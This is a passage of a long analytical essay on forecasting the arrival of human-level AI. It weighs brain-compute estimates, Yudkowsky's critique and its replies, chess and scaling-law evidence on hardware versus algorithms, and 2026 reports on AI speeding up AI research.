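Most published estimates of the brain's computing power count signals. Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 signals a second and got 10^16. Max Tegmark took 10^11 neurons with 10^4 connections each and one signal a second, which gives 10^15. Robert Freitas started with only 10^10 neurons and 1,000 synapses each, and counted 10^14 bits a second. He then divided by 64, because large computers handle 64 bits at a time, to get roughly 10^12. Carlsmith points out that such figures differ mainly in the assumed number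 of synapses and rate of firing. All of them count signals at synapses, so they would all be poor guides if that is the wrong thing to count.

Estimates rise steeply when the author thinks more of the brain's detail matters. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, in case a neuron's branches also compute, and reached 10^19 for a simulation of a particular person's brain. Paul Thagard counted proteins instead of neurons and got 10^21. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10^43 for simulating every molecule's random behaviour.

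Freitas's estimate and the estimate for simulating the brain's molecules differ by 31 orders of magnitude, but it would be unfair to cite that range against the forecasters. Simulating a brain's molecules is a different task from doing the brain's work, much as simulating every atom in a pocket calculator takes far more computing than adding does. Carlsmith asked only how much computing would be enough for the work. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that the work requires more than 10^21.

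Carlsmith considered even these figures uncertain. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet in 2020 nobody had a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in it, the methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processes information. If those methods fail on a chip that engineers designed, there is some reason to doubt estimates of what matters in a brain.

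Carlsmith also grants much of what Yudkowsky says about the threshold. He compares his task to planning a brick bridge with only one existing bridge to study. Counting that bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but not the minimum needed. If the existing bridge is steel, it hardly makes sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to it without saying what the number is for. He therefore avoids claiming to have found the number of operations equivalent to the brain. He also assumes throughout that the right software is available, though it "may be very hard to create".

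At the prices in his report, many laboratories in 2020 could afford computing power equal to his middle estimate for the brain. A V100, a processor often used for AI, did about 10^14 operations per second and cost roughly $10,000. Ten of them would have reached that estimate for $100,000, though memory and the speed of moving data might have raised the price.

### What an error in the threshold does to the date

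An error in the threshold moves the hardware date by the doubling time multiplied by log₂ of the error:

| Threshold wrong by a factor of | Doublings | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 100 | 6.6 | 7 years | 10 years | 17 years |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 years | 20 years | 33 years |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years |

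In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a fictional Moravec boasts that two tenfold errors in the same direction would move his date by only about seven years. That is correct if computing power doubles every year. If it doubles every 18 months, the shift is ten years, and at the slower rate Cotra assumed for chip prices, it is nearly seventeen.

Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans a factor of 10,000, but it gives a much narrower range of dates. If the middle of the range gives a hardware date of 2030 and computing doubles every 18 months, the ends give 2020 and 2040. Defenders of the method consider this robust. A forecaster can be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction and miss the date by only about ten years, which is accurate enough to rule out the view that the hardware is 500 years away.

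To a critic, a twenty-year uncertainty leaves most of the question unanswered. A government deciding whether to pass a law this year would act differently if the machine were two years away than if it were twenty-two years away. The logarithm also shrinks any error in the threshold, whether or not the threshold is the right one. If the date hardly moves when the brain estimate changes, that confirms only the arithmetic, which Yudkowsky never disputed.

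The calculation also treats the threshold as fixed, although it falls as researchers learn more. Yudkowsky describes two lines, one for the computing that people have and one for the computing they need. The first rises and the second falls, so he is confident that they will cross. If both move at steady rates, the time until they do is

years = log₂(T ÷ C) ÷ (g + a)

where T is the computing needed now, C is the computing available now, g is the number of times a year that available computing doubles, and a is the number of times a year that better methods halve the requirement. Suppose the computing available is a millionth of what is needed, and doubles every 18 months. Without better methods the lines cross in 30 years. If methods halve the requirement every two and a half years, they cross in about 19, and if methods cut it to a third every year, in about nine. The last two rates are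 close to what Cotra assumed and what later data showed. Confusing them costs ten years, as much as getting the brain estimate wrong by a factor of 100.

Cotra's model does let the computing requirement fall over time, but Yudkowsky objects to the assumption that it halves steadily. That assumption treats progress as doing the same thing with less computing, while he expects the builders of AGI to do something different. He argues that if methods had halved the requirement every two to three years since 2006, then 2006 methods with about fifty times as much computing as 2021 methods used should have matched anything AI could do in 2021. That is hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks more than a few layers deep. A threefold yearly improvement over the same fifteen years would raise the factor from fifty to about 14 million, which is less implausible. But Yudkowsky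 can answer that some old methods would not have matched 2021 results with any amount of computing, in which case no rate of improvement describes what happened.

He also suspects that loosely known inputs let forecasters reach an answer that feels reasonable. The writer Charles Platt remarked that forecasts always put AI thirty years ahead, and Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050. This is weak evidence for his suspicion, because a sound method could also give thirty years once, and Cotra's error had an ordinary explanation in the data on algorithms.

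### Replies from Shulman and others

The researcher Carl Shulman gave the most substantial reply, in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He wrote that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude since AI began, while human labour in the field had grown by only a few. Based on experiments that separate the two, he also thought that hardware explained more of the progress than labour did. If so, a forecaster should use computing power, labour and time together, but give computing power the most attention because it changes the most.

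Shulman thinks a forecaster can learn something about dates without knowing how much computing power human-level intelligence requires. Evolution produced intelligence with a finite amount of computing, so a requirement far above that amount is unlikely. A machine with less computing power than an insect's brain would probably fall short. Companies were increasing their spending so fast that they would soon cross much of the remaining range between these limits. The chance of success should therefore be high in the decade or so after 2021, and lower in each later year if growth then slows.

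For example, GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, and another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought that 10^35 would probably be enough for transformative AI with the methods of 2020. That leaves twelve tenfold steps. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of them, and companies cross four in a decade, they have a one-in-three chance of reaching it in that decade. The forecaster can give a probability for each decade without having to say where the threshold is.

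This seems to me the best answer to the IQ example, though it relies on knowing roughly where the range ends.

 

Kokotajlo's figure is a judgement about what people could do with that much computing, and someone who expects today's methods to stall would not accept it. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of AI safety, questioned what such a figure even meant. If the methods of 2020 stop improving at some point, extra computing will not turn them into a human-level machine, and the amount of computing required "with 2020 methods" may be astronomically large.

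Kosoy also questioned Shulman's comparison of hardware with labour. Methods can change a great deal while the number of researchers stays the same. She asked whether a reasonable amount of extra computing power would let the search technique of older chess programs match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, could ever compete with GPT-3.

Mark Xu offered a way to reconcile the two views, in which each method makes good use of computing up to some limit and gains little beyond it. Below the old method's limit, a new method may be only modestly better, but it keeps improving after the old one has stopped. On this account, performance keeps rising with computing because researchers supply new methods quickly enough. Kosoy found it suspicious that the relation between computing and performance would stay smooth across such different methods. Even if it did, she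 thought, that would justify using biology as an upper limit, but not the neural-network anchors to which Cotra's model gives most of the weight.

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character representing Open Philanthropy raises the same possibility, suggesting that the calculation gives at least a soft upper limit on the computing power a machine will need. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the design would work, and says he suspects a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. The character objects that this contradicts his claim that the 2050 estimate is predictably too late. If the design might never work, the estimate could just as well be too early. Yudkowsky concedes the point and separates the two claims. He says people can learn very little from the biological calculation, and that his own view, which he reached in another way, is that AGI will come sooner. He doesn't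 explain how he reached it in any detail, so readers have much less reason to accept the earlier date than to accept his criticism.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, complained that Yudkowsky had said the method never works without comparing it with another. His impression was that forecasts based on biology had done fairly well by comparison. Oliver Habryka answered that Yudkowsky tries to point towards an alternative in the essay but doesn't fully get there. Yudkowsky does advise people to adopt plans that would work with two years' warning or less. That is sensible if being ready early means giving up little. If it means giving up a lot, people still need to know how likely an early arrival is, and Yudkowsky is reluctant to give those probabilities.

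### Ignorance in both directions

People who reject hardware forecasts often conclude that human-level machines must be far away. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) did so in *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil. He had learned from mathematics that when a problem looks hopeless, it is better to look for an easier one that has to be solved first, and AI seemed to have many of those. He had also worked in AI as a student and found that the field was making exciting progress but had a very long way to go. He thought a science could be succeeding and still be far from its final goal. If forced to guess, he expected "many more centuries or millennia" of work, with some room for surprises.

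Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he agreed Moore's law was no use for timing AI, since the timing depended on research breakthroughs. But he argued that Aaronson's poor information about the timing was not evidence of a long wait. A problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years away or a hundred. His examples were heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy, which he said had looked fifty years off or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still did five years before.

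Yudkowsky is right about the logic. Aaronson had good reasons to doubt Kurzweil's date of 2045, but they were not reasons to prefer 2500. Yudkowsky's examples are less convincing, because he picked two inventions that arrived. Many others that looked fifty years away have not arrived, so how difficult an invention seems is poor evidence either way about when it will come.

Yudkowsky returned to the point in 2021 with a character called Humbali, who insists that anyone unsure of an early date should spread the probability more widely and so move the median later. But widening a forecast this way can make it more confident about the near future. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster with an extremely wide distribution whose median is 50,000 years away. Humbali's rule would count this forecast as very modest, yet it implies about a 99 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in the next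 thousand years.

Astral Codex Ten describes the same mistake among people who dismissed Cotra's report. They assumed that nothing unusual would happen soon because her model might be wrong. The model did turn out to be wrong, but because AI progressed faster than it predicted.

Yudkowsky's past predictions give some support to his doubts about timing. In 1999 he gave 2020 as the most realistic estimate for a self-improving AI that would surpass humanity, and he once had a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". By 2021 he declined to name a year, but admitted that he behaved like someone whose median estimate was well before 2050. He expected either that current methods would succeed soon or that researchers would find better ones before the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten judges that this reasoning has held up so far. The largest change in methods since then came around 2024, when developers began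 to let models do more computing before they answer. Astral Codex Ten doesn't consider this change big enough to overturn Cotra's approach. Yudkowsky also suspected that scaled-up language models would soon level off, but the trends have mostly continued.

### An estimate below one percent

Hardware can also be used to argue for a late date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for a contest that Open Philanthropy held to test its own views. The judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at a drug company, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. Their "transformative AGI" is a higher bar than human-level machine intelligence, because it has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at scale and for no more than a human would cost.

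They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| Machines learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
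| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplied together, the ten probabilities come to 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. They defend their method by saying that the steps are general enough that no route to AGI avoids them, and that each probability already assumes a world on its way to AGI. It is hard to hold that assumption through ten estimates, and someone who drifts even slightly towards the unconditional probability of each event will get a total that is much too low.

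The lowest figure, 16 percent, depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second and thought there was an 80 percent chance that AGI would need a rate within four orders of magnitude of that. They judged existing hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and expected it to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years.

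Carlsmith's middle estimate is 100,000 to a million times lower, enough to close the whole gap. Ten V100 chips supply his 10^15 operations per second for $100,000, or less than $4 an hour over three years of continuous use, before electricity. A million of the same chips would supply 10^20 operations per second at about $380,000 an hour. So the hardware either became cheap enough long ago or is still thousands of times too expensive, depending only on the brain estimate. This strongly supports Yudkowsky's complaint, although here the doubtful threshold makes AI look distant instead of near.

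The estimate depends on doubts about algorithms, learning and robots and on the chance of disruption, as well as on hardware. If the running cost were certain to fall far enough, it would rise only to 2.5 percent, and if the supply of chips and power were certain too, to about 5.4 percent.

Some of these premises look weaker in 2026 than in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of fast learning at only 40 percent because people acquire many skills through years of feedback, which they thought would be hard to compress for machines. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems were close to completing tasks that take people a full day. This doesn't show that a machine can learn any new job as quickly as a person, but it makes their estimates of 60 percent for the algorithms and 40 percent for fast learning look low. They also doubted that investors would pay for an enormous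 expansion of chip production with uncertain returns. Companies have since built data centres on a huge scale, though they have spent far less than the largest expansion Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered would cost.

Their expectation for hardware has been more accurate. A hundredfold improvement in 15 years means doubling about every 27 months. That is slightly faster than the rate Cotra assumed, which has proved nearly right. But better algorithms have cut the cost of training much faster than better hardware has, and if running costs fall in a similar way, a machine could meet the $25 limit with much less improvement in chips. For work that AI can already do, no one now needs a brain estimate to check the cost, because it appears on the operator's bill.

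## Whether more computing power brings more intelligence

Shulman's reply to Yudkowsky relied on the claim that hardware had done more for AI than human labour had. Moravec made a similar claim when he blamed AI's decades of slow progress on slow computers. Such claims are hard to check because, since about 2010, the computing that goes into AI has grown enormously, but so have the number of researchers, their budgets and their stock of useful methods. A graph of AI ability against any one of these would slope upwards, as would a graph against attendance at AI conferences, so the slope alone can't show how much hardware contributed.

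The causes also affect one another. Money buys both chips and researchers, and faster chips let researchers test more ideas. To separate their effects, someone has to change one cause and hold the others constant.

### Old chess programs on new machines

Chess is a good way to test this because old programs still run on new computers, new programs can be run at the speed of old computers, and the Elo rating gives their strength as a number. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the points in their games.

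*Measuring hardware overhang* describes tests of Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. The experimenter ran about 10,000 matches between the program, slower versions of itself and a series of older programs, varying the number of positions it could examine. Old benchmark results showed what kind of machine each limit corresponded to. The program still played at Garry Kasparov's level of about 2,850 points at 68 MIPS, and a desktop PC from 1994 could do 70 MIPS. With better software, an ordinary PC could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him using 480 special chess chips. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts the same program at about 3,000 points on a 1997 desktop computer.

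The experimenter estimated that the better software was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude more computing, or about ten years of hardware progress. The gain looks even larger using Moravec's rating of Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, which is more than 40,000 times what Stockfish needed, though converting the speed of chess chips into ordinary instructions takes some guesswork. Anyone who had taken Deep Blue's speed as the minimum for championship chess would have greatly overestimated the computing it requires.

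Hardware still mattered. The new software's advantage shrank on 386-generation PCs, which were too slow to do much with any method. Leela Chess Zero, a program that uses a neural network, was even less suited to slow machines than Stockfish. Developing Stockfish also takes computing power, because its developers test new versions by playing them against old ones. Programmers who had only 1994 PCs might never have developed the program, even though those PCs could have run it.

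Paul Christiano asked for the reverse experiment, running an old program on a new machine, and *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports the attempt. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games to a modern Stockfish. Losing every game doesn't show how much weaker it is, so the experimenter compared two programs closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Good home computers became about eight times faster between those years, and that speedup raised Stockfish 3 by 189 rating points. The full gap between the two programs is 379 points on a list that compares many programs and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so faster hardware accounts for 30 to 50 percent of the progress and better software for the rest.

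Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer version on the same machine. Over eight years, software therefore contributed the equivalent of five doublings of computing and hardware contributed three, which agrees fairly well with the split in rating points. The experimenter tested only very fast games, and the proportions might differ in slower ones.

Chess partly supports both Moravec and his critics. More computing power made a fixed program stronger, but the programs improved at least as much as the machines. Chess is also a narrow test, because a program like Stockfish does nearly all its computing while it plays, whereas recent forecasts project the computing used in training.

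### Scaling laws

The closest equivalent for language models is to train a series of them with the same design, varying only their size and the amount of text they learn from. Jared Kaplan and colleagues did this in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues did it again in 2022. Both groups fitted curves, now known as scaling laws, to the results. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give the 2022 version:

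L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. E is the loss that remains no matter how large the model is, since nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text.

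More computing reduces the loss, but slowly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in their own experiments that the removable part of the loss falls as computing raised to the power of −0.093. At that rate, ten times as much computing removes about a fifth of that part, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much. The 2022 study used different data and found an exponent of −0.154, so halving it would take about 90 times as much. Either way, companies could see such steady progress only because they increased computing so fast.

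The history of these laws also shows that a curve can fit every available point and still give wrong predictions for the next few orders of magnitude. Kaplan recommended that developers put most of any extra computing into larger models, while Hoffmann recommended increasing model size and text equally. As Gundlach and colleagues explain, the two recipes work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan tested, but their results diverge at larger sizes. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models and partly to leaving some of the parameters out of the count. By 2023, a developer following Kaplan's recipe would have needed nearly four times as much computing for the same result.

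Even a correct scaling law predicts only a model's loss, which is perplexity on another scale and no better a guide to what the model will be able to do. The law's constants also apply to only one design, so a company can use the law to predict the results of scaling up that design, but not whether somebody will invent a better one next year.

Since 2024 developers have found other uses for computing that the 2022 formula doesn't cover. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. "Reasoning" models also write out long chains of thought before they answer, which shifts computing from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute, though at a much higher running cost.

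Models soon get nearly everything right on most tests, so researchers need a measure of progress that outlasts individual tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for placing models and tests on one scale without assuming anything about how ability depends on computing power. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses a scale of this kind and reports that the best models have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

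The acceleration coincides roughly with the arrival of reasoning models, but its cause is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that reinforcement learning, reasoning and the use of more computing power when running models all spread within a few months of each other. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure draws on a programming test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

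Part of the gain may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of spending on computing. While that part is small, a company can multiply it many times without raising total spending much, but later it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

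### How fast methods improve

Better methods should account for much of the progress that more computing does not explain. Ho and colleagues tried to measure both contributions. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of Wikipedia articles and other text, and fitted a version of the scaling law in which each parameter and each word of text becomes more useful every year. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months. Even a halving every 14 months is faster than Moore's law.

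At the central rate, better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power between 2014 and 2023, while computing power itself grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5 to 40 percent to better methods. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for instance, about 81 percent of the gain came from scale. These figures are the best support in the data for Shulman's claim, although they compare hardware with methods and not directly with labour.

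Ho and colleagues cautioned that they never observed a 22,000-fold gain between any two models, because nobody in 2014 had trained a language model with anything like modern amounts of computing. They also acknowledged that new methods and larger scale had tended to arrive together. This makes their effects hard to tell apart, because the statistical model needs cases where one changed without the other, and there were few.

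Firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best methods, so a statistical comparison between firms can credit one with the effect of the other, and the error could go in either direction. To address this, *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) uses experiments in which the methods stay fixed. Compared with these experiments, the statistical estimates seem to understate the value of extra text and so overstate the improvement in methods, on a first estimate by a factor of about nine. If that held for all of the measured progress, the computing power needed for a given level of performance would halve only every six years, slower than Moore's law.

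Other estimates go the opposite way. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (December 2025) estimates how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. A 60-fold drop each year would mean a halving about every two months. Objections in the discussion below the post were that developers increasingly train for the tests, which makes later models look more efficient than they are, and that reasoning models may do well with less training because they do more computing when they answer. Matching an existing model is also easier than building a better one, because developers already know that it can be done.

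These estimates measure partly different things, but six years is still very far from two months. John Crox's correction of Cotra's forecast uses a three-fold yearly improvement, which is close to Ho's figure and a reasonable central value. But Crox's date of 2030 is less certain than it appears when given as a single number.

### Better methods that need bigger machines

Gundlach and colleagues took a more direct approach and looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They started with a small transformer, the type of network that has dominated language modelling since 2017, removed one later improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the network needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They also overlapped, so although multiplying the separate savings, including the transformer's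 own, gave a factor of 21.7, the combined saving was only a factor of 7.9.

Even after adding published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, they could account for less than a hundredfold of the 22,000-fold gain. They suspected that some inventions save more computing at larger scale, so they trained transformers and LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The gap between the two widened as the models grew. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy score, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

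By extending these curves to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at this breakdown:

| Change in method | Saving in computing at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| From Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's | 3.7-fold |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The two largest items, which make up 88 percent of the total measured in doublings, depend on scale. For a developer limited to 10^16 operations, progress in methods over the period might have been worth a factor of only 20, compared with the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives in a decade.

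Measured algorithmic progress can depend on the size of models as well as on new inventions. Suppose somebody invents a better network whose advantage over the old kind grows with size. If companies then train larger models every year, the measured advantage also grows every year, and a statistician would record steady progress in methods although nobody has invented anything since. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which progress is 63 percent a year when they compare new models with LSTMs, and zero when they compare the same models with ordinary transformers.

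Gundlach's account might also explain why Ho and colleagues saw no slowdown after 2018, even though progress should have slowed if the transformer was the one great invention. On this account, progress continued because the models kept getting larger. Mark Xu had proposed much the same in his exchange with Vanessa Kosoy.

The extrapolation is long, though. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 assume that curves from these small networks hold at a vastly larger scale. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Its total is still less than a sixth of Ho's. The finding that gains depend on scale seems fairly solid to me, because the gap widened within the range the experiments covered, but the 88 percent is much less certain.

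Forecasts usually leave out this complication. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), treats better methods as a single multiplier on computing, and its documentation lists this as a limitation. Cotra's model also assumes that the rate at which methods improve doesn't depend on hardware. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slower growth in computing would also slow the apparent progress in methods. It might even prevent some discoveries, because an invention that helps only at large scale can look useless in a small test.

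### What the curve measures now

Moravec and Kurzweil extended a price curve, whereas recent forecasters usually extend training compute, which grows much faster. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the training compute of notable models. Over ten years that is about 1.3 million-fold, or roughly 20 doublings. Moore's law accounts for five of these, so the other fifteen have to come from larger budgets and longer training runs.

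Crox's figures allow a rough split for the period since 2020. Longer training runs probably account for most of the gap between the 3.6-fold yearly growth he found and the 2.8-fold growth in the forecast he was checking. Cotra's assumption about prices then gives this:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.3-fold | about 20% |
| More spending | 2.1-fold | about 60% |
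| Longer training | 1.3-fold | about 20% |

The exact figures are uncertain, but the order of the items would stay the same even with a fair amount of error. Only about a fifth of the growth comes from the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil plotted. The rest comes from companies' decisions, which can't go on in the same way for long. If a run takes 100 days now and runs lengthen 1.3-fold a year, a run will take a whole year in about five years. Well before then, a rival could start later with better chips and methods and finish first. If spending on the largest run rises 2.1-fold a year from the $1 billion that Cotra expected for 2025, it will reach about $1.7 trillion in 2035.

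For now, growing revenue is helping to pay for more computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and had been growing about tenfold a year, can keep up that rate once it earns most of the industry's revenue.

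Electricity and equipment may set a tighter limit. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly double the present amount. According to Asianet Newsable's report on the outlook, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, growth is held back by delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. At 4.1-fold a year, training compute would grow more than a thousandfold in five years, while the electricity for all data centres doubles. More efficient chips will cover part of the difference, and companies can use a larger share of their machines for a single training run, but these two changes probably can't supply a factor of several hundred.

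What a slowdown would do to the forecasts depends on whether methods need scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has training compute. In their model, investment in computing also drives the progress in methods, so a slowdown in one carries over to the other. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Take a millionfold shortfall, computing that grows 3.6-fold a year and methods that improve threefold:

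| Assumption | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Both continue at the present pace | 5.8 |
| Growth in computing halves, methods continue | 7.9 |
| Growth in computing halves, methods slow in proportion | 11.6 |

Here "halves" means half as many doublings a year. The last two rows differ by nearly four years, although the forecaster makes the same assumption about hardware in both.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2026

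All of these estimates assume that human researchers find the better methods. By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of that work, and two laboratories gave different accounts of how much effect it had.

METR staff examined Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They saw internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

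*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that division. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it allowed several interpretations. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with no change in the rate before or after it. The faster trend appears when the internal models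 are added to the graph.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated what it would take to double the pace of progress in AI capability. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She measures capability by effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and Crox's growth rates give slightly more than 3.

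Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing doesn't increase, four times as much labour doubles the rate of discovery, and nine times as much triples it. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra estimates a 4- to 9-fold increase in labour. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. The two figures are close, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally.

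METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't prove that intelligence can grow without more computing. The AI systems that help with research also run on chips. When a company hands research to thousands of copies of a model, it uses computing in place of labour, and charts of training compute don't include that use. The answer to Hanson's question about how quickly researchers could complete the necessary trials therefore depends more on hardware than it did in 1998.

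Google DeepMind gave the opposite account in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states in consecutive section headings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. Argon had scored above the company's trend, and Decrypt reported that month that Google DeepMind credited this to more computing and organisational investment, as someone who thinks hardware drives progress would expect.

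The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, then seemed to take a different view. He told the Financial Times in an interview published on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists design, tuning, training data and debugging among the jobs that AI now helps with. The statements may be compatible, because AI can do many parts of the work without shortening the whole if the remaining parts determine how long it takes. Three more models had also appeared since the October report. But Kavukcuoglu's statement in an interview is not a measurement, whereas the October finding came from a formal assessment.

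Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also differ. The effects of computing, staff and AI assistance are hard to separate because all three rise together, which is an old problem. Both companies have the data to separate them, but neither has published enough for outsiders to do so.

### What each side can claim

In experiments where only computing power changed, machines performed better with more of it. Stockfish 3 played better chess on a faster machine, and language models of a fixed design predicted text better as they grew. These results don't affect Searle's argument, which was about consciousness.

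Forecasters in Moravec's tradition can say that scale accounts for most of the improvement in language models up to 2023. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, these forecasters can also credit scale with part of the progress in methods, since that part would not have happened on small machines. They have less reason to trust their dates, because the price curve they extended for decades now supplies about a fifth of the growth in training compute, and how long the rest continues depends on budgets and power stations.

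This evidence most strongly supports forecasts that include algorithmic progress, but those forecasts also need the most revision. They need to assume that algorithmic progress slows when growth in computing power slows and speeds up when AI does more of the research. Nobody has measured either effect well. Over the next few years, the two could largely cancel out, or one could be much larger than the other.

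Comparing two well-known kinds of network strengthens Yudkowsky's objection to a fixed ratio between brains and machines, because even these networks have no single ratio between them. A transformer needs about 8 times less computation than an LSTM in a small experiment and, by extrapolation, several hundred times less in a large training run. Researchers can build both networks and run them side by side, which they can't do with a brain and a machine that doesn't exist yet.

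## How the forecasts have turned out

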